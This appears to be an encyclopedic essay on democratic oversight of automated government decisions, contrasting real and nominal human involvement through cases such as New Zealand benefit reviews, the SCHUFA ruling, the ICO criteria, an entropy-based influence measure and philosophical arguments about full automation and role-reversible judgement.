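# Democratic oversight of automation: choosing full automation, and knowing how automated decisions are

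## The question, and the difference between actual and apparent human involvement

Democratic oversight of automation is the public's control, through votes, laws and public bodies, over which decisions about people it hands to machines. It raises the questions of whether a society can rightly automate a whole class of decisions, such as tax assessments or disability budgets, and whether its members know how much of the deciding humans still do. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) connected these questions. They asked what happens when people only appear to be involved in a decision, or when they appear absent but are in fact deciding. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether keeping people involved makes automated decisions more accurate or more legitimate.

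In a yearly check on an unemployment benefit, for example, the agency has to find out whether the claimant still qualifies, and at what rate. An official can do this alone, by reading the file and perhaps telephoning the claimant, or with a machine's advice. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps select which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. The department told IBTimes UK that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). In a third arrangement, software works out the result and an official signs it.

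In other cases, software makes the decision alone. New Zealand's benefit agency renews Jobseeker Support automatically when a claimant meets all the criteria, as Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) explains. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) describes the regular reviews. Claimants see the information the ministry holds about them. If a claimant confirms it, the software continues the payment at the current rate, and if the claimant doesn't answer in time, it suspends the payment. Staff handle cases where a claimant reports a change, and some where the claimant reports none, such as those of certain people who have declared no change in their costs or income for three years. The ministry defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". The bill, which widens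 the use of such decisions, became law on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

A decision domain is a set of decisions of the same kind made under the same rules, such as parking fines, bail, or reviews of a jobseeker's benefit. The degree of automation in a domain is how far a machine, rather than a person's judgement, determines the outcomes of individual cases. A domain is fully automated when no person has real influence on those outcomes. A person's involvement is nominal when they have a role in the procedure but no real influence on the outcome. An official who signs the software's results may be only nominally involved, or may read each file and send some back.

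The degree of automation can vary in more than one way. In New Zealand, the software settles some reviews entirely and passes the rest to staff, so the degree depends on the share of cases the software settles. Where an official decides every case with a machine's recommendation, it depends on how much weight the official gives that recommendation. A statement that a domain is "mostly automated" could mean either.

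How far a human is involved also depends on what counts as part of the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, illustrate this with a lift. If the task is to move the cabin to a requested floor, no human takes part, since lifts no longer have operators. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. The British trial has the same ambiguity. Staff decide what happens to a claim under review, but a model helps decide which claims are reviewed. In New Zealand a claimant can ask for a review of an automated decision, which a person then carries out. It is clearer to call this two decisions, one automated and one human, than to call the claim half automated.

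### What a person can do while the system runs

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by what would happen without the person. A person has a constitutive role when the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and a corrective role when the process reaches a decision by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose the official falls ill and nobody replaces her. Her role was constitutive if the reviews pile up, and corrective at most if they go out as usual.

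Older scales of automation do not capture this difference. Baum and Laux give the example of the well-known scale published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. This is only one step up the scale, but it reverses the causal effect of an official's silence, which blocks the decision at level five and lets it through at level six.

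A compulsory signature counts as constitutive however routine it is, so a constitutive role can be nominal. Baum and Laux warn that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement is not overseeing anything. A corrective role, by contrast, can have real influence. Even if nineteen cases in twenty don't need her, a supervisor who stops a wrongful suspension in the twentieth changes the outcome for those claimants.

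Whether a corrective role can help a given claimant depends on timing. A supervisor who can stop a suspension before it takes effect can change that case, even if she reviews the day's suspensions in one batch. An auditor who reads last week's logs can only change how the software treats later cases. Baum and Laux also recognise an anticipatory form of correction, in which someone sets limits on the system beforehand and revises them based on how it behaves. This too changes the process rather than individual decisions. A domain could therefore have diligent auditors and careful rule-setters and still be fully automated, because none of them intervenes in a case before its outcome takes effect.

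Whether a process needs a person and how much that person contributes are separate questions. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) grade the contribution by how far human answers can alter what the machine computes, and they use a route planner as their example. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the result through or halt it, as when the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and the person supplies the final answer, as when the driver chooses from several routes. In "involved interaction", the work passes back and forth, as when the planner and the driver work out the whole journey together, from the time of departure to the number of stops. An official who can only sign or refuse to sign is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because nothing leaves the office without her. She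 is also a trivial monitor in Chiodo and colleagues' terms, because she can't use what she knows about the claimant to change the amount.

Similar scales exist for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named for the user's role. A "collaborator" plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An "approver" gets involved only when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. The paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as one of the open questions for the approver role, and this is the same problem as the signing official's.

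People who only design or train a system hold neither role in a case. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues leave them out because they are concerned with how the system affects the particular person whose case it handles. They add that all technical systems have human makers, so a definition that included every developer would make it hard to draw meaningful lines. Chiodo and colleagues also set aside human input in training and development. A parliament that sets the income limit for a benefit affects every claim, but nobody would say that it decided any one of them. A programmer who sets a threshold is in a similar position. She sets it for all cases at once, before the claimant's case exists, so she cannot respond to the claimant's particular circumstances.

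Crootof and colleagues use a similarly narrow definition and then argue that it misleads. Humans choose the design and the training data, frame the question that the system answers, and carry out its conclusions. A regulator who looks only for the person in the individual case will miss all of them. Their example is the European Union's data protection law, whose rule on "solely automated" decisions attaches to the last step and so may miss an earlier automated score that shaped it. (The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap: in the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.)

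The objection is sound as a point about power. Designers have a great deal of it, and Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, count them among those whose power over other people needs justifying. But their power is over the domain as a whole, so knowing that somebody wrote the program doesn't tell a claimant whether anyone considered her circumstances.

### Four combinations

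Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as involved only if that person has some meaningful influence on particular cases. Moving a case up the queue or deciding that it merits more resources is enough, even if the person does not influence the result. They ask the usual question, whether a human is involved, and also whether a human appears to be. The two answers give a table with four cells. Their own names for the cells are in quotation marks.

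| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to have it** | Openly human decision ("manifest humanity"): a doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Overstated human involvement ("skeuomorphic humanity"): a counter clerk who cannot depart from the rules |
| **No person appears to have it** | Understated human involvement ("faux automation"): a delivery robot that distant workers guide | Openly automated decision ("full automation"): a lottery |

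A person can appear to be making a decision that they have no power to change. For example, a clerk at an American motor vehicle office tells a visitor that an insurance card on a phone screen won't be accepted. The visitor thinks a good enough argument might change the answer because it comes from a human, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. A rulebook can produce this effect without a computer. Such human involvement is called skeuomorphic, after "skeuomorph", a design feature kept after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Human involvement can also be hidden. In 2019, the Kiwibot, a robot that delivered food around the University of California's Berkeley campus, appeared to direct itself, but workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds.

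Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use "full automation" only for the cell where the machine is visible. The clerk's office is just as fully automated in the sense that no person there has real influence on the outcome, although someone appears to.

The table uses influence as the test of human involvement. Crootof and colleagues do not require that the human in the loop be effective, because they wanted to survey laws that put people into automated systems without ensuring that those people can do anything. Under their definition, the clerk is in the loop, so her apparent role can't be distinguished from her actual one. Comparing the two requires the stricter definition and a way to tell real influence from nominal influence.

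Brennan-Marquez and colleagues admit that the four cells simplify. Actual involvement is a matter of degree, because a person can have more or less discretion. Apparent involvement is too, because people may know that a human is present but be mistaken about what that human does, and some users may understand a system better than others. The British trial shows how people can misunderstand the human role without being told anything false. A claimant who hears that staff make every decision may correctly believe it and still not know that a model helped to put her claim in front of them. Few real domains are likely to fit entirely in one cell, and it will often be more useful to say how far the apparent human role exceeds or falls short of the actual one.

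### The democratic question

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues then ask whether "we the people" are comfortable in principle with automating a given domain. They also ask whether the public can consider that question robustly when apparent human involvement differs from actual involvement.

The words "in principle" exclude the faults of any particular system from the question. Suppose New Zealand's software made fewer mistakes than the staff whose work it takes over. Two people who agreed about the error rates could still disagree about whether a person should look at a claim before payments stop. One could hold that someone should, and the other could reply that a rule that leaves no room for discretion doesn't need an official to apply it.

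Accuracy is therefore a different question, though it may weigh heavily in people's decisions. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the British reviews, says that only 21 per cent of the reviews find a payment error. That figure is relevant to whether the reviews are worth the distress they cause. Even if it rose to 90 per cent, the public would still have to decide whether it wants a model to help choose whom officials investigate.

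Whether a decision is fair to one person is a separate question from whether software should make it. If software stops a claimant's payment by mistake, she may ask for a review, and a member of staff may restore the money. That corrects the mistake but doesn't settle whether software should stop payments at all. Fairness between groups doesn't settle it either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in their textbook on fairness and machine learning, puts the question of whether to deploy a system at all before that of whether it treats groups alike. One of their examples is facial analysis, where equalizing error rates between racial groups does not answer people who object to its use for oppression.

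Stone and Mittelstadt want to separate legitimacy more sharply from other values, and they list that chapter among the works that confuse them. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may hold power from how the holder must use it and for what ends. For example, Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail and Joe may not, even if Joe is better at judging risk.

They also distinguish legitimacy from public approval, which complicates the word "comfortable". The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light. If comfort means only what an opinion poll would record, a public can be comfortable with an arrangement it has misunderstood. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not define "robustly", but it most naturally means that the answer should not change when people learn who actually decides. They say that a mismatch between actual and apparent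 human involvement is an obstacle whichever answer is correct. Suppose software suspends people's benefits, and voters are content with this because they believe officials make the decisions. Those voters have approved of officials deciding, but have not yet been asked about software doing so.

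## When a person's involvement is real and when it is nominal

A person's involvement in a case is real when the outcome depends on what she concludes about it. For example, an official who must approve or reject a machine's proposal to suspend someone's benefit needs the authority to reject the proposal, the competence to judge it, some independence from it, information about the claimant, and enough time. If she lacks one of these, her involvement may be only nominal.

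In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) used the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise automated process. He looked at self-driving cars, police searches of air passengers, and the moderation of Facebook posts.

### Five conditions

A reviewer's other strengths are useless without authority. The clerk at the motor vehicle office may be experienced, unhurried and in agreement with the visitor, but she still has to refuse the insurance card. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe this as a double bind, in which an organisation gives someone a role but withholds the power to carry it out.

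Authority can also exist only on paper. In Wagner's border case, software uses booking records and social media data to estimate which passengers may be criminals, and police officers decide whom to search. In theory the officers can ignore the software, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they would, partly because police forces use each search to check whether the software is picking the right people. He bases this on conversations with people who know the field, and has no count of how often officers let a passenger go.

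A reviewer who lacks competence can follow the machine, which adds nothing, or guess, which changes some outcomes for reasons unconnected with the claimant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems for long periods wears away the skills that oversight requires. They build on what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more the machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moments when she must step in. An official who calculated benefits by hand for ten years may be better at checking the software that replaced her calculations than a successor who has only ever seen finished results.

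The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. Douer and Meyer point out that people sometimes have to decide based only on automated outputs they cannot evaluate themselves. A bank employee who receives a credit score without the data behind it cannot check the score. She may still be able to disagree with it if she has the applicant's payslips and is free to use them.

The time a person needs depends on the task. Wagner cites Frontex, the EU's border agency, as saying that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That may be long enough to compare a face with a photograph, but hardly long enough to ask why software has linked a passenger to drug smuggling. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each item. Drivers of partly automated cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate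 control, so they can do little in an emergency that demands a faster response.

A reviewer with authority, skill, a full file and enough time may still defer to the machine. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. An agency could reduce anchoring by having officials record their view before they see the machine's proposal, though this would use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. An official can treat the machine's output as evidence and still be independent, provided that other evidence could change her mind.

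Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. They include the time available, the person's qualifications, her access to information, and her "agency", by which he means authority that she regularly uses. The remaining three concern the conditions of the job:

- Liability: the more legal blame the person bears for failures, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps her there to take it.
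- Support: help with demanding or disturbing work, such as psychological care for moderators, counts against quasi-automation.
- Adaptation: the more the person has to adjust to the system, instead of the system serving her, the more the process is quasi-automated.

Wagner's criteria are matters of degree and have no set thresholds, so two inspectors could apply them to the same office and disagree. Liability is a weak sign of nominal involvement unless the person also has little control. Surgeons, for example, bear a great deal of liability but also decide a great deal. Wagner thinks that someone who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate machine would also rarely disagree.

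### What the law asks of the reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. If any signature were enough to exempt a decision, an organisation could avoid the rule by employing someone to sign. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, addressed this in guidelines it drafted in 2017 and finalised in 2018. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that, under the draft, an organisation could not escape the restriction by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

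According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the Working Party wanted oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer had to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person had added. An organisation has to infer that the reviewer also needs time and independence, because a thorough assessment is impossible without them.

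In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice focused on the automated score rather than on the people who used it. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that this would leave her with nobody to ask. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender didn't have the details needed to give her one.

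The CJEU (2023) held that when a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The company that produces the score therefore can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a lender's nominal reviewer. But the refusals don't show why the banks' staff agreed with the scores. If the scores were accurate, loan officers who examined every application thoroughly might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

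Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules for law enforcement, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also require anyone applying this test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* noted that the bill would let a minister decide by regulation when human involvement is meaningful.

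The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that British law has generally permitted solely automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026. Before then, it prohibited them with narrow exceptions. A British organisation now has less to lose by admitting that its reviewers are nominal.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, put forward criteria for meaningful human involvement for consultation in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She should do this in every case,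 because decisions missed by occasional spot checks have had no human involvement. She must also act before the decision applies to the person, and the organisation should record what she did. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and human involvement is meaningful if a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

The ICO's draft has a gap where software applies a simple rule. Like Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, the ICO does not count a system's designers as involved in its decisions. But it also suggests that when a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and software applies that rule, a human has made the decision. The intended distinction is that the software in this example has not evaluated anyone's personal information. On this reading, software that stops a claimant's payment whenever a form arrives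 late might fall outside the rules on automated decisions, even though no person looks at the case.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger safeguards, and its report of 14 September 2026 concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee was concerned about reviewers who lack the information or independence to scrutinise the machine's result. The committee thus made explicit what the Working Party had only implied, that the reviewer's opinion must be more than a reflection of the output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, was writing in a personal capacity. According to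 Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for responding to the report passed without any commitments.

### When software limits the reasoning

All these tests concern a person who receives an answer from a machine. The US Social Security Administration uses a system that shapes decisions without giving an answer. Its examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide whether someone qualifies for disability benefits. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes examiners through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, using a series of screens and required fields. It then uses their answers to generate the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

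The examiner weighs the evidence and decides, but the software determines the order in which she considers the evidence, which options she sees at each stage and how she sets out her reasons. In one update, the agency blocked examiners from using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination, so that they would not do so inadvertently. It made this change in the software and did not change the regulation.

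An eCAT examiner could meet all of the ICO's criteria. Two examiners who read the same medical file differently can also reach different decisions, so the outcome depends on them and their involvement is real. But their involvement is narrower than it appears whenever the excluded reasoning would have led to a different result.

A rulebook can restrict an official as tightly as software can, but she and the court can both read it. Talbert is concerned that a line of reasoning that eCAT excludes never reaches the record. A judge then cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected it or never had the option.

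Talbert contrasts eCAT with a risk assessment tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains migrants. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert considers this the stronger example because the change eliminated a whole outcome. Its effect has also been estimated, whereas for eCAT, Talbert documents a blocked rule but doesn't estimate how many claims would have ended differently. The agency that uses eCAT could find out by giving the same files to examiners with and without the tool.

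### Evidence from offices and firms

From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The low override rate alone could also mean that staff checked the profiles carefully and found them right, but the evidence about working conditions makes rubber-stamping more likely. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

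ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software found mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process helped it pay routine claims faster and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

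At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. A few claims may have received proper attention, but most cannot have. Cigna's reply is about how a refusal affects the patient's care, and doesn't establish that a doctor exercised medical judgement before the company refused to pay.

Organisations generally describe their own oversight favourably. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. However, A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO, after contact with more than 30 employers about recruitment tools, found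 that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. These employers are not a representative sample, and recruitment may be worse than other fields. Even so, a firm's statement that it checks outputs is weak evidence that anyone could have changed them.

The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. Only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported making them in 2024, though 10 per cent of the large ones did. The ICO observes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that these systems retain some human involvement. They may, but the classification does not show whether that involvement is real, and systems with only nominal reviewers should be counted as making automated decisions.

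In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) asked whether people can do what oversight policies expect of them. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions. Others had stricter requirements. Canada required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems, and Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions involving facial recognition. Green then reviewed research on how people work with algorithms. The vast majority of it suggested that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions these policies assign them.

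Green concludes that human oversight policies fail to help and also do harm, because they give governments false confidence in faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and get public approval.

Green's findings concern whether oversight protects people, and an overseer can have influence without protecting them. A judge who often overrides a risk score has plenty of influence, even if the overrides usually make the decision worse. The findings are therefore evidence of nominal involvement only where people fail by deferring to the machine. If they fail by overriding it badly, their involvement is real, though the case for involving them is weaker.

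Mitchell and colleagues update the argument with studies of AI agents. Users who must approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some of this evidence comes from programmers' own accounts. Benefits officials work with different material, but they too face a long run of requests that nearly always deserve approval.

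Green wants governments to stop relying on individual reviewers as their main safeguard, while Mitchell and colleagues want to equip reviewers better, with pauses at important points, rotation between tasks, training to recognise fatigue, and practice that maintains their skills. Testing whether such measures turn a nominal reviewer into a real one requires a way to measure the reviewer's influence.

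### Measuring influence

The override rate is easy to calculate and hard to interpret. Douer and Meyer propose a more elaborate measure, which they developed for systems such as automated weapons. It gives the share of the uncertainty about outcomes that remains once the machine's output is known. In its simple form it is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's output, such as "refuse", and Z is the final outcome. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person learns the machine's output. Douer and Meyer model the system without internal random noise, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human. The measure is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome,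 and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

An illustrative example shows how this works. A system recommends refusing 5,000 of 10,000 claims and granting the other 5,000. Officials reverse 1 per cent each way, so they grant 50 of the claims marked for refusal and refuse 50 of those marked for approval. The final totals are still 5,000 and 5,000, and H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome correctly 99 times in 100. The remaining uncertainty is

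H(Z | Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

The officials' share is therefore about 0.08. It is larger than the override rate of 0.01 because entropy gives rare events extra weight. If officials reversed 11 per cent of decisions each way, their share would be about 0.5.

The measure can show differences that the override rate does not. Suppose the system recommends refusing only 100 of the 10,000 claims, and officials again reverse 1 per cent of its recommendations each way. They grant one claim marked for refusal and refuse 99 marked for approval, so half of the 198 refusals come from officials. The measure rises to about 0.58, while the override rate is still 1 per cent.

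Douer and Meyer found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and they conclude that broad promises to keep a human in the loop are misleading. They acknowledge that their model assumes stable behaviour over time, an assumption that is doubtful if reviewers tire or lose their skills.

A more basic limitation is that the measure counts every unpredictable departure from the machine as a human contribution, whatever the reason. An official who reversed recommendations by tossing a coin would score 1, while one who investigated every claim thoroughly and always agreed with an accurate machine would score 0. eCAT produces no recommendation to override and no verdict to condition on, so neither figure would capture the reasoning that the software excludes.

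In a planted-error test, a supervisor slips recommendations she knows are wrong into the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch. Neither the override rate nor the entropy measure shows this. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims as in the first example. Both reverse 1 per cent each way, so both have an override rate of 1 per cent and a human share of 0.08. Each then receives 200 planted errors on top of its ordinary work. The first office catches 180 and the second catches 2.

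The second office reversed 1 per cent of the planted errors, the same rate at which it reverses other decisions, so its reversals have no visible connection with whether the machine is right. The first office caught 90 per cent of the planted errors. If it is equally good at finding real errors, and its 100 ordinary reversals were all corrections, the machine made only about 111 errors in the 10,000 claims. Careful officials checking such an accurate machine would be expected to produce the first office's low override rate.

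An office that rejected every recommendation would catch all 200 errors, so the catch rate has to be compared with how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer use in their model, does this with a quantity called d′. It measures how well a reviewer can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, separately from how ready she is to object. Under the theory's standard assumptions, d′ is about 0 for the second office and at least 3.6 for the first, even if all of the first office's ordinary reversals were mistakes.

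The supervisor must remove the planted cases before they affect a real claimant. The planted errors must resemble those the machine makes, because obvious mistakes would make a careless office look diligent. The supervisor should also count an error as caught only if the reviewer could have changed the outcome. An official who notices that a suspension is wrong but has no authority to stop it is still only nominally involved.

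Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so an agency cannot test officials by planting errors in the machine's recommendations. For example, officials may reasonably disagree about whether a claimant's illness excuses a late form. The agency could instead give different officials copies of the same file, some with a machine recommendation to suspend payment and others with a recommendation to continue it. If nearly all the officials follow whichever recommendation they receive, the machine is deciding those cases.

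## Whether a public can rightly choose full automation

A public doesn't gain the right to fully automate a domain of decisions just by knowing the facts and wanting to. A well-informed majority could vote to disenfranchise a minority, for example, and the choice would still be wrong. Some objections to full automation, if they succeeded, would likewise make it wrong even if an informed public chose it. Others would only set conditions on it, such as a right of appeal to a person.

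The objections apply differently to speeding fines, income tax, bail and disability support. For speeding fines, a camera measures a car's speed, software reads the number plate, and the fine follows from a fixed scale. For income tax, software applies published rates and allowances to a person's income. For bail, a court decides whether someone awaiting trial may go home, often by estimating whether she will flee or commit a crime. For disability support, an agency decides what help a person needs and how much to pay for it. In all four, a public could fully automate the original decisions and still keep human appeals.

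### The case for full automation

Software that applies a rule gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas officials are less consistent. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of American federal sentencing. Until 2005, judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then gave them more discretion, and the differences between their sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq doubts that the judges were responding to differences between offenders that the guidelines had ignored.

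Automation can also save time and money. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time it takes to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, which a human referee would review and sign. This is not formally full automation, but a referee with only a few minutes per case may be involved in name only. The time saved matters a great deal to a claimant who can't pay her rent until the ruling arrives.

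Insisting on human judgement can make results worse. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human selection, which found far fewer. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released reoffended. The study estimated that machine forecasts could halve that figure. Such estimates are uncertain, because nobody can observe whether the defendants kept in jail would have reoffended if released.

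Some people also value a machine because it has no personal feelings about them, whereas an official may dislike a claimant's accent or remember an old quarrel. However, a system trained on past decisions can reproduce the prejudices of the officials who made them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that people may accept full automation in two kinds of domain. These are enforcement that is low-stakes, uncontroversial and routine, and the allocation of large burdens or benefits where nobody wants a judgement about who deserves what, as in a lottery. A country that picks conscripts by lot, for example, does so to keep officials from deciding whose lives to put at risk.

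These considerations support the following argument:

1. A public may decide, through fair procedures, how the state makes decisions of a given kind, as long as it violates nobody's rights.
2. In some domains, the public can state in advance everything that should affect the outcome, or wants nothing about the person to affect it.
3. In those domains, an official's discretion adds delay, cost, inconsistency and a risk of bias, and contributes nothing that the public wants.
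4. Full automation in those domains violates nobody's rights, provided that people can get mistakes corrected.
5. The public may therefore choose full automation in those domains.

This argument covers only domains where the public has already settled what matters, so it doesn't depend on the broader claim that machines judge better than people in general. Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise that broader claim in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They reply to writers who infer from the flaws of human judgement that machines would be an improvement, and they point out that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

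Speeding fines and income tax calculations fit it well. Bail and disability support do not, because no legislature can list every fact that might bear on a person's needs or future conduct. A defender of automation in those domains has to argue that a statistical system predicts or assesses well enough without such a list. Even if the system is accurate, there is still the question of who is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who stays in jail before trial. Authorising such a tool does not mean that voters have chosen the facts it uses, and if the company chooses them, it is exercising a power that nobody gave it.

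### Role reversal

In a democracy, people who judge others can usually expect that others may one day judge them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this is part of what makes judgement acceptable between equals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Among equals, one person may judge another only if she could come to stand in the other's place and face the same kind of judgement.
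2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to jail or depend on a benefit.
3. Machines should therefore not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she may one day be a defendant herself, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. This argument does not depend on how accurate a machine's verdicts would be. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot jurors and judges only once there are robot defendants.

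Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because it serves other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve by other means. If role reversal matters because it discourages judges from imposing burdens that they would refuse to bear themselves, a public could get the same protection by making sure that the people who adopt an automated rule also live under it. Speeding cameras and income tax meet this test, since most of the voters and legislators who approve them also drive and pay tax.

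The reply is weaker for bail and disability support, because most voters don't expect to need either. But human decision-makers often fall short of the ideal in these cases too. A judge with a secure salary has little reason to imagine herself in jail awaiting trial. Much of the existing system fails if role reversal requires a realistic chance of changing places, but role reversal offers defendants little protection if a theoretical chance is enough. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could still answer that a judge who could be a defendant at least knows what a night in jail would be like for her, which no machine can know.

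In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Mercy, as people usually understand it, goes to someone whom the rules don't entitle to it. Software could halve the fine of anyone below a certain income, but the legislature would already have granted that reduction to everyone in the group.

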